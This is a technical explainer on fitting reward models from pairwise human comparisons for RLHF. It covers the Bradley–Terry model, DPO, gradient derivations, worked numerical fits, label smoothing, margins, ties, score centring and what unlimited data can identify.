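# Training a reward model from pairwise comparisons: what is estimated, what the true latent reward does, and how the loss gradient becomes biased

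## Comparisons, hidden rewards and the use of a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers fit it to records of people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. The method assumes that some hidden quantity governs those choices, and the reward model is trained to estimate that quantity from the choices alone.

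### Why people compare instead of scoring

A score out of ten carries more information than a choice between two things, which is a single bit, but scores are less consistent. One person may give a 7 to something another would give a 5, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say they collected comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring.

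*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured how often people made errors when scoring items and when comparing them. It used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for every item, while the others saw the items in pairs and said which had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings so that they could compare the two groups. People who estimated distances between cities got the order wrong 46% of the time when they gave figures and 17% of the time when they compared. For the areas of circles, the error fell from 18% to 6%. The task closest to judging prose was rating advertising taglines, which has no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead. These fell only slightly, from 31% with scores to 29% with comparisons.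 Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, although the comparing group had fewer answers to give because each comparison covers two items.

Comparisons may have a larger advantage over ratings for matters of taste than for taglines. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Comparisons still had an advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, and it tended to be larger on subjective dimensions such as artistic conception.

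When the judge is another language model, the evidence is more mixed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed on the order of two responses at a rate of 0.877 when they compared them directly and 0.746 when they scored each one separately. That result concerns the particular attributes under study; for general quality, separate scores were already more reliable. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), ratings are cheaper and quickly give rough information about many items, while comparisons cost more but separate the items at the top. Comparisons are worth their higher price to a developer refining an already competent model, who mostly needs to tell good responses from slightly better ones.

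Comparisons don't set a zero point, because someone who prefers one painting to another may think both are superb or both are dreadful. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept some of the ratings to anchor their scale. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no ratings to fix its zero point.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Given a prompt such as "Explain to a child why the sky is blue", a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and running it draws one response at random according to those probabilities. This makes the model a *policy*, written π, where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Training starts from a model that developers have usually already tuned on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the *reference policy* π_ref.

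The first step is to obtain two responses, a and b. The *pair-sampling distribution* μ determines which two the judge sees. According to *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose pairs, research papers most often draw both responses independently from the policy in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and several baselines with human-written summaries. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

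Next comes the label. Suppose that response a describes sunlight bouncing off the air, and that response b recites the physics of scattering with an equation. A judge picks a. Another judge, or the same one on another day, might pick b, so the theory has to describe a probability and not a verdict. It assumes that each response has a *true latent reward* r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that the gap between two such numbers fixes how often judges prefer one response to the other. The *Bradley–Terry model* makes this exact:

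P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If r*(x, a) is 2 and r*(x, b) is 1, the *reward gap* Δr is 1, and judges prefer a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or about 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula, so the comparisons can't determine a zero point for the reward.

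A preference rate of 73% is easy to confuse with a rate of agreement between judges. Two judges who each independently prefer a with probability 0.73 agree only when both pick a or both pick b, which happens about 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, that agreement rate would correspond to a preference rate of about 84% and a gap of about 1.6. Gaps vary between real pairs, and there is also serious doubt about whether a single r* can account for the choices of many different people.

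The developer then fits the reward model to the labels. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number. The result is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The developer chooses θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, with r_θ in place of r*. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

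The last step trains the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They maximise

E[r_θ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses from the policy. The second term is a penalty. The *KL divergence* KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and it is zero when the two policies coincide. The number β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

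A developer would prefer to maximise something slightly different, the *true objective*:

J(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The two expressions are the same except that training uses the reward model r_θ in place of the true reward r* in J, because nobody has access to r*. The quality of a reward model depends on how much harm this substitution does.

### The same fit without a separate reward model

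Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to merge the last two steps. Their method, DPO, begins from a known fact about the penalised objective. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high reward, and a smaller β means a steeper tilt. Suppose the sky prompt had only two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, with a reward gap of 1. At β = 1 the best policy would choose the better response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds in its favour would be e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

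The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for a and b and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves the *implicit reward*, β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. π_θ is already the best policy for this reward. DPO replaces r_θ with this expression and minimises the same loss on the same labels, so it needs no separate reward network or reinforcement learning stage.

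Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of response a relative to the reference policy and halves that of response b. The implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference for a of only 53%. For a gap of 1 at this β, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000.

Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the change of variables loses no generality, because for every reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Results about the Bradley–Terry loss therefore carry over between the two methods when the networks are flexible enough. In DPO, however, the parameters θ belong to the policy itself, so each step that reduces the loss also changes the policy, and one can ask directly whether the step increases J.

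### Origins

The statistics are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which models how an observer compares items such as specimens of handwriting. Each specimen has a place on a "psychological continuum" of excellence, and the observer's impression of it is that place plus normally distributed noise. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the logistic version in 1929, with a "playing strength" for each competitor in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application.

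Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their judges compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of their answers, gathered in less than an hour. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to a wide range of instructions, and labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. These systems have since been superseded, but the way they fitted the reward is still in use, and Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry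 reward model as the most common type.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who work on reward models use "bias" to mean at least three different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

One is a *wrong limit*, meaning that even with unlimited labels, the fit may converge to a reward function that does not reproduce the judges' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network can represent the right reward, the fit recovers the judges' choice probabilities on the pairs that occur in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model fails, the fit converges to an approximation, and more labels of the same kind only estimate that approximation more precisely.

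Training moves the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, opposite to the loss gradient. The gradient is *misaligned* when this is not also the direction that increases J fastest. This can happen even when minimizing the loss would give the correct policy. Feng and colleagues show that it does happen when both responses in each pair are ordinary samples from the current policy. With a limited budget for labels, training stops well before convergence, so misaligned steps can lead to a worse final policy.

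The remaining problem is that some labelled pairs contribute far more to the gradient than others. In DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, a pair gets more weight the more the implicit reward favours the rejected response. This helps when the model is mistaken. But when the model has the order right and the judge mislabelled the pair, the bad label gets as much weight as a valid correction would, because nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

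## Fitting the reward model: loss, gradient and a worked example

Each of these problems comes from one loss function or from its gradient, and both take only a few lines to derive.

### From recorded choices to a loss

Take n recorded comparisons. In each one, a judge read a prompt x, chose one response, y⁺, and rejected another, y⁻. The reward model predicts a gap between them:

d = r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻).

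The Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(d). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these n numbers, and maximum likelihood means making this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(d_i).

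The loss for a single pair is −log σ(d), which equals log(1 + e^(−d)). When the two responses get equal scores, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, so training usually starts near that value. The loss falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 lower.

This is logistic regression on reward gaps, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes it. If a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers h(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·h(x, y), then the reward gap is d = w·(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)). Fitting w is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must change a probability p to 1 − p, such as 0.73 to 0.27.

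### The gradient of one pair

The derivative of log σ(d) with respect to d is 1 − σ(d), so the chain rule gives

∇_θ[−log σ(d)] = (σ(d) − 1) · (∇_θ r_θ(x, y⁺) − ∇_θ r_θ(x, y⁻)).

The first factor stays between −1 and 0, however wrong the model is about a pair. Its size, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the reward model assigns to the judge choosing the other response. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher, and about 0.95 when it scores 3 lower.

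The second factor is a vector in parameter space, the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score. Training steps against the loss gradient, and the first factor is negative, so each step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A parameter that affects both scores equally gets no update. The vector's length depends on how differently the network represents the two responses, which is another reason some pairs produce larger updates than others.

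Suppose that many judges compare the same two responses, a and b, and a fraction p of them choose a. Let d be r_θ(a) − r_θ(b), regardless of which response a judge chooses. Each choice of a contributes σ(d) − 1 to the derivative of the loss with respect to d, and each choice of b contributes σ(d), so the average is σ(d) − p. This average is zero when σ(d), the predicted probability that a judge chooses a, equals the observed fraction p.

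### Two fits by hand

If a beats b in three of four trials, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 3/4, which gives a reward gap of d = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The average loss there is 0.562, and no reward function can achieve a lower loss on these trials because b won one of the four. If a won 300 of 400 trials, the estimated gap would be the same, but its standard error, 1/√(np(1 − p)), would fall from about 1.15 to 0.12. Four trials are therefore weak evidence about which response is better.

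Now add a third response, c, and compare each pair four times. Suppose a beats b 3–1, a beats c 4–0, and b and c split their comparisons 2–2. That gives a seven wins, b three and c two. Let each response have its own free score, starting at zero. When one adds up the gradients of all twelve comparisons, the derivative for each score is simply the number of wins the current scores predict for that response, minus the number it actually had. With a step size of 0.25, each update is

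new score = old score + 0.25 × (actual wins − predicted wins).

All scores start equal, so the model predicts four wins for each response. The first step raises a by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and lowers b by 0.25 and c by 0.50.

| Step | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Predicted wins (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 6.03, 3.32, 2.64 |
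| 2 | 0.99 | −0.33 | −0.66 | 6.52, 3.17, 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | −0.37 | −0.74 | 6.72, 3.10, 2.18 |
| 4 | 1.18 | −0.40 | −0.78 | 6.83, 3.06, 2.11 |
| Limit | 1.31 | −0.45 | −0.86 | 7.00, 3.00, 2.00 |

By the twelfth step every score is within 0.01 of its limit. We can check the answer with an equation of Zermelo's, which *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) uses as its starting point. The equation uses strengths, e^r, which here are 3.70, 0.64 and 0.42. At the maximum, a's strength must equal its wins divided by the sum of 4/(a's strength + opponent's strength) over its two opponents. That is 7/(4/4.34 + 4/4.12), which equals 3.70.

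The fit matches each response's total wins but not the record of each pair. It predicts that a beats b 85% of the time (the data have 75%), that a beats c 90% of the time (100%) and that b beats c 60% of the time (50%). Three responses have three pairwise win rates but only two independent score gaps, so one score per response usually can't reproduce all three rates. With four trials per pair, the mismatch could easily be due to chance. If it persisted no matter how many trials were added, the Bradley–Terry model would be wrong for these responses.

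### When the scores run off to infinity

In this example the scores stayed finite even though a never lost to c, because c had beaten b and b had beaten a. In general, the comparison graph must be *strongly connected*, meaning that however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. Fang and colleagues credit this condition to a 1957 result of Ford's. A finite set of best scores exists if and only if the condition holds, and it is then unique except that a constant can be added to all the scores.

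If b's single win over a is changed to a loss, the condition fails. Nothing has then beaten a, so raising a's score always makes the record more probable. The factor 1 − σ(d) is positive at every finite gap d, so the updates never stop. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the label, which sets a target probability of exactly 1 that only an infinite gap can reach. The gradient shrinks like e^(−d), so the gap grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

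A common remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared scores to the loss and guarantees a finite answer. If a beats b in their only comparison and the penalty is 0.05d², the fitted gap d is about 1.6, a size set by the penalty rather than by anything the judge did.

### One network for every response

Undefeated responses are normal in preference data for language models because a response typically appears in only one comparison (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*). N responses therefore come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. If every response in a reward-model dataset had its own free score,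 each pair would be disconnected from the others and have one undefeated winner. Fitting would then widen the score gap in every pair without bound, and the scores could not be used to predict the reward of a new response.

A shared network avoids this problem because it computes every score from the text with the same parameters. If a judge rejects an answer meant for a child because it contains an equation, the resulting update also changes the scores of other answers with equations. The network can therefore learn from comparisons of similar responses instead of repeated comparisons of the same one.

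This changes the condition for a finite maximum. With a linear reward w·h(x, y), the weights grow without bound if some w gives the chosen response the higher reward in every training pair, since doubling that w lowers the loss on all of them. A network large enough to memorise its training set can usually also give the chosen response the higher reward in every pair.

Sun and colleagues prove that the shared approach predicts choice probabilities accurately given enough data. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into D numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers, that pairs with a near-certain outcome are rare, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a truncated KL divergence, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−k/(k + D)), up to logarithmic factors,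 where n is the amount of data and k is larger for smoother rewards.

So sparse comparisons are not an obstacle in principle, but the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful for embeddings of realistic size. With D = 2,000 and k = 4, the exponent is about 0.002, so halving the bound would take more than 10^150 times as much data. In practice, reward models learn from tens of thousands of pairs, so the rewards they learn presumably depend on far fewer directions than the theorem allows for.

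The same analysis implies that the fit estimates large gaps poorly. A small error in a probability p becomes an error in the gap when divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair that judges decide the same way 99 times in 100. The same small error in p therefore produces an error in the gap about 25 times as large for the second pair as for the first.

### Is the pairwise loss necessary?

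A developer who only wants to pick the best response can use any score that ranks responses correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore propose splitting up the pairs, labeling every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, and training an ordinary classifier on single responses. Its log-odds are then used as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against its typical opponents. This average varies less than the chance of beating one particular opponent, so it should be easier to learn from noisy labels.

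An experiment with more than 12,000 training runs compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" datasets. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with enough added noise to make between 5% and 38% of them wrong. Each newly trained model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for every test prompt, and the existing model's noise-free score measured the quality of that pick. The classifiers generally picked better responses, particularly when around 30% or more of the labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

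Human labels may fall between these two cases. If every pair had the same gap, the agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues report would mean that about 16% of choices go against the majority.

The test also favours methods that recover only the order of the rewards, because picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order. The true objective J also depends on the gaps between rewards. Its best policy weights each response by exp(r/β), so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, even though the order stays the same. These experiments therefore don't show that a developer who trains with a KL penalty can safely switch to the classifier.

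Neither method requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. In the same experiments, labels that compared answers to different prompts produced better reward models than same-prompt labels, with the largest gains when the answers to each prompt were close in quality. Such comparisons are easy for a simulated judge, which scores every answer on one scale. They are harder for a person, who might have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation.

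### Architecture and length of training

According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the layer added to the language model in the standard recipe computes the score from the last token of the response, and both training and use ignore the outputs at earlier tokens. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can reflect the whole response. Because the network starts as a trained language model, it only has to learn from the comparisons which of the features it already represents make a response better.

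The main choice is how much of the network to retrain. *CRISP* (2026) retrains all of it, in models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a model of one billion parameters and trains only a small head of about a million, on 8,000 pairs. Freezing takes less compute and reduces the capacity for memorising, but the reward can then use only what the frozen model already represents. The head in *CRISP* includes a constant term and the one in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) does not, but this difference doesn't matter because a constant adds the same amount to both scores, so its gradient is always zero.

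Better data can greatly improve a reward model without any change to the loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, reports that the earlier Skywork reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averages 70.1 over seven benchmarks. Its successor of the same size and model family averages 85.8.

Most developers go through the data only once. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model, tried longer schedules and got its best results from a single pass. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), accuracy on held-out pairs also peaked after one pass, while the training loss dropped sharply after each further one, a sign that the network had memorised individual pairs. Once a network can put every training pair in the recorded order, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gaps, including those in mislabelled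 pairs, just as the score of a response that never loses a comparison can grow without limit.

Training for more than one pass over the data can also work well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several recent projects that got strong results with two or more passes, and its researchers tried one, two and three.

Rankings can cause overfitting even within a single pass over the data, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into the dataset separately. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, which also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the gradient.

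### Softer labels and margins

*Label smoothing* replaces the target probability of 1 with 1 − ε. The loss for a pair becomes −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d), which is smallest at a finite gap, d = log((1 − ε)/ε). This gap is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) uses a target of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which limits the gap but has little effect on gaps of ordinary size.

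Heavier smoothing distorts the fit when repeated or similar comparisons already reflect the judges' uncertainty. If a wins three times in four, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the effective target from 0.75 to 0.70 and the fitted gap from 1.10 to 0.85, however much data there is. It is better to use an estimate of each pair's actual choice probability as the target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests estimating it from several people's votes or an AI judge's scores, so that if 70% of judges prefer a, the target is 0.7.

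Many datasets also record how strongly a judge preferred the chosen response. Meta's Llama 2 converted this strength into a margin m in the loss −log σ(d − m), so a stronger preference needs a wider gap between the rewards to reach the same loss. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) supports using margins, arguing that ignoring the distance between responses can lead to overfitting, especially on noisy data. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instead multiplies −log σ(d) by the strength of the preference, and cites earlier evidence that this scaled loss works better than either a margin or the plain loss.

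A margin changes what the scores mean. In the two-response example, a margin of 1 on all four labels would raise the fitted gap from 1.10 to 1.78, so σ(d) would no longer match the observed 75%. Scaling changes how much each pair counts, so doubling the weight of all four labels would leave the gap at 1.10.

When nobody has recorded the strength of each preference, indirect signs may help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by strength using response times or agreement between judges. Using response times assumes that people decide faster when one option is clearly better. The method ranks only within similar groups, such as comparisons by the same person, because some people are slow even when their preference is strong. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy.

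### Centring the scores

Pairwise comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect the policy that maximises the penalised reward, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. But the zero point matters when a developer compares scores between prompts or combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives the example of taking the lowest of several models' scores as a cautious estimate, which is meaningless if each model has a different zero. The paper adds a small multiple of (r_θ(x, y⁺) + r_θ(x, y⁻))² to the loss, which draws the average score of each pair towards zero.

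For a single isolated pair, the penalty on the sum of the two scores sets their zero point without changing the gap between them. With three responses to one prompt, all three pair sums are zero only if all three scores are zero, so a strong penalty also shrinks the gaps.

Recent results suggest that centring helps mainly with comparisons between prompts. In *PerSPL* (2026), a centring penalty with weight 0.1 reduced the held-out loss across prompts by 0.159 on one dataset and 0.093 on another. On ordinary same-prompt pairs, a weight of 0.01 reduced the loss by only 0.0064 and 0.0021. *BaseReward* (2025) tested weights up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) keeps the penalty and reports that it separates good mathematical answers from bad ones more clearly.

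### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so when a judge finds two responses equally good, developers can discard the pair or give it a target of 0.5. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the 0.5 target for "indifferent" judgements about game clips, and *Command A* uses it for trusted ties. With this target, the loss reaches its minimum of log 2 when the two scores are equal, so training on a tied pair pulls the scores together.

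Statisticians have extended the model to predict ties directly, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two of these extensions to language models. In the Rao–Kupper model, a response must clear a threshold to win, so a beats b with probability σ(Δr − log t) and b beats a with probability σ(−Δr − log t), where t ≥ 1. The remaining probability is that of a tie. In Davidson's model, the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie are proportional to e^(r(a)), e^(r(b)) and ν√(e^(r(a))·e^(r(b))), where a larger ν makes ties more common.

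We can use these models to calculate how the simpler treatments of ties affect the fitted gap. In this example, the true gap is 2, with t = 2 and ν = 1, so that under either model a third of comparisons between responses with equal reward are ties. If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties leaves the fitted gap at 2, because the odds among decided comparisons are still e². If the Rao–Kupper model is right, discarding ties inflates the gap to about 2.5. Labelling ties 0.5 shrinks it in both cases, to about 1.3 under Davidson's model and 1.8 under Rao and Kupper's.

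Choosing between them requires data in which people could declare a tie, and such data are scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which fits reward models with a tie option, lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation of its experiments.

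## What unlimited data recover when a true latent reward exists

Some problems in fitting a reward model come from having too few comparisons. For instance, an undefeated response gets an ever-growing score only because the data do not yet include a comparison it lost. Unlimited comparisons would remove these problems and leave only those caused by the loss itself. In that limit, the average loss over a dataset becomes the *population loss*, the average over all prompts, pairs and labels. The reward function that minimises it is the *population target*.

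### Three jobs for one quantity

In the theory, the true latent reward r* generates the labels, is the quantity that the reward model estimates, and determines through J which policies are better. Each of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold, although using one symbol for all three suggests otherwise.

Suppose a judge knows exactly how good each response is but picks the worse one by mistake in one comparison out of ten. Quality is still worth estimating and maximising, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists more serious failures, such as judges who disagree with one another, or who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. There may then be no single r* to estimate.

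Even when judges follow r*, estimation fails if the network is too small to represent r* or if the judges never see the pairs needed to identify it.

When judges follow a stable r* that rewards the wrong thing, the only problem is that r* is the wrong standard for judging the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model could reproduce this labeller's choices perfectly, and the policy with the highest J would then give confident wrong answers.

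Synthetic data can separate the jobs in a similar way. Suppose a developer takes every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, with no judge involved. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two responses are independent draws given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with

r*(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the response under the strong and the weak model. A latent reward therefore exists and the fit can recover it, but it measures how typical a response is of the strong model, quirks of style included. If the weak model is also the reference policy and β = 1, the best policy is proportional to p₋ · (p₊/p₋), which is just the strong model.

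### Splitting the population loss

Assume for now that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent r*. Take one pair of responses, a and b. Let p = σ(r*(a) − r*(b)) be the true probability that a judge chooses a, and let q = σ(r_θ(a) − r_θ(b)) be the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. A fraction p of the labels cost −log q each and the rest cost −log(1 − q), so the average loss on this pair is

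−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) splits the average into two parts:

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket is the entropy of the judges' choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is, and no reward model can change it. The second is the KL divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If judges choose a with probability p = 0.75, the entropy is 0.562. The divergence is 0.131 for a model that predicts q = 0.5 and 0.092 for one that predicts q = 0.9.

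Averaging over prompts and over the pairs that μ produces gives the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

population loss = constant + average over compared pairs of KL(p ‖ q).

Setting r_θ equal to r* makes every KL term zero, so no reward function can do better. Any other minimiser must also make every term zero, except on a set of pairs with zero probability under μ. A zero term means q = p, and because σ is strictly increasing, the two reward gaps must then be equal. The fit therefore recovers the true gap on every pair that μ covers.

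This limit does not depend on how often μ produces each pair. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that judges see the top two together 98% of the time and the bottom two the other 2%. The excess loss is 0.98 times one KL term plus 0.02 times the other, and the sum is zero only if both terms are. The fit therefore recovers both gaps of 1, and with them the gap of 2 between the best and worst responses, although nobody compared those two directly. Frequencies matter when no available reward function can make every term zero, because the fit then has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others.

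The theorem concerns the global minimum, which training may not reach. Pukdee and colleagues tested the limit on 16 artificial items whose true scores came from a small neural network. The learner had the same architecture, so it could represent those scores. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.9 with 32,768. Quadrupling the data reduced the error by only another 0.1 points. Training always lasted 200 passes, so part of the remaining error may come from the optimiser rather than from too little data.

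The same argument applies to DPO, with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r_θ. If the gaps in this implicit reward match those of r* on every pair, π_θ is the policy that maximises J.

### What the comparisons leave open

The rewards r* and r* + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt, fit the comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent. The extra term adds E[f(x)] to J for every policy, because a policy doesn't choose the prompts, so the best policy stays the same. Conversely, for a given β, the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, up to a function of the prompt. With full coverage, then, comparisons determine everything about the reward except a function of the prompt, which is also the only part that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

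The constant can still affect the training algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt, to reduce their variance. Christiano and colleagues also gave the rewards a mean of zero, because the comparisons don't determine that mean.

A more serious problem arises when no comparison links two groups of responses to the same prompt, because the data then leave the reward gap between the groups undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has two answers in verse and two in prose, and that judges compare verse only with verse and prose only with prose. Adding 0.5 to the rewards of both verse answers changes no compared gap, so the loss stays the same. Suppose also that the true rewards are 1 and 0 within each group and that all four answers are equally likely under π_ref. The optimal policy under the true reward gives verse half the probability.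 With the extra 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives verse e^5 ≈ 148 times the probability of prose, or 99.3% of the total. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem in datasets that compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code. The undetermined offset changes the policy if the poems and code answer the same prompt, but is only another f(x) if they answer different prompts.

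With unlimited data, a chain of comparisons between two responses is enough to determine the gap between their rewards. With finite data, the comparison graph also had to be strongly connected, with wins running in both directions. Unlimited data meet this requirement along any chain, because each response in a compared pair wins some of the comparisons as long as their true gap is finite.

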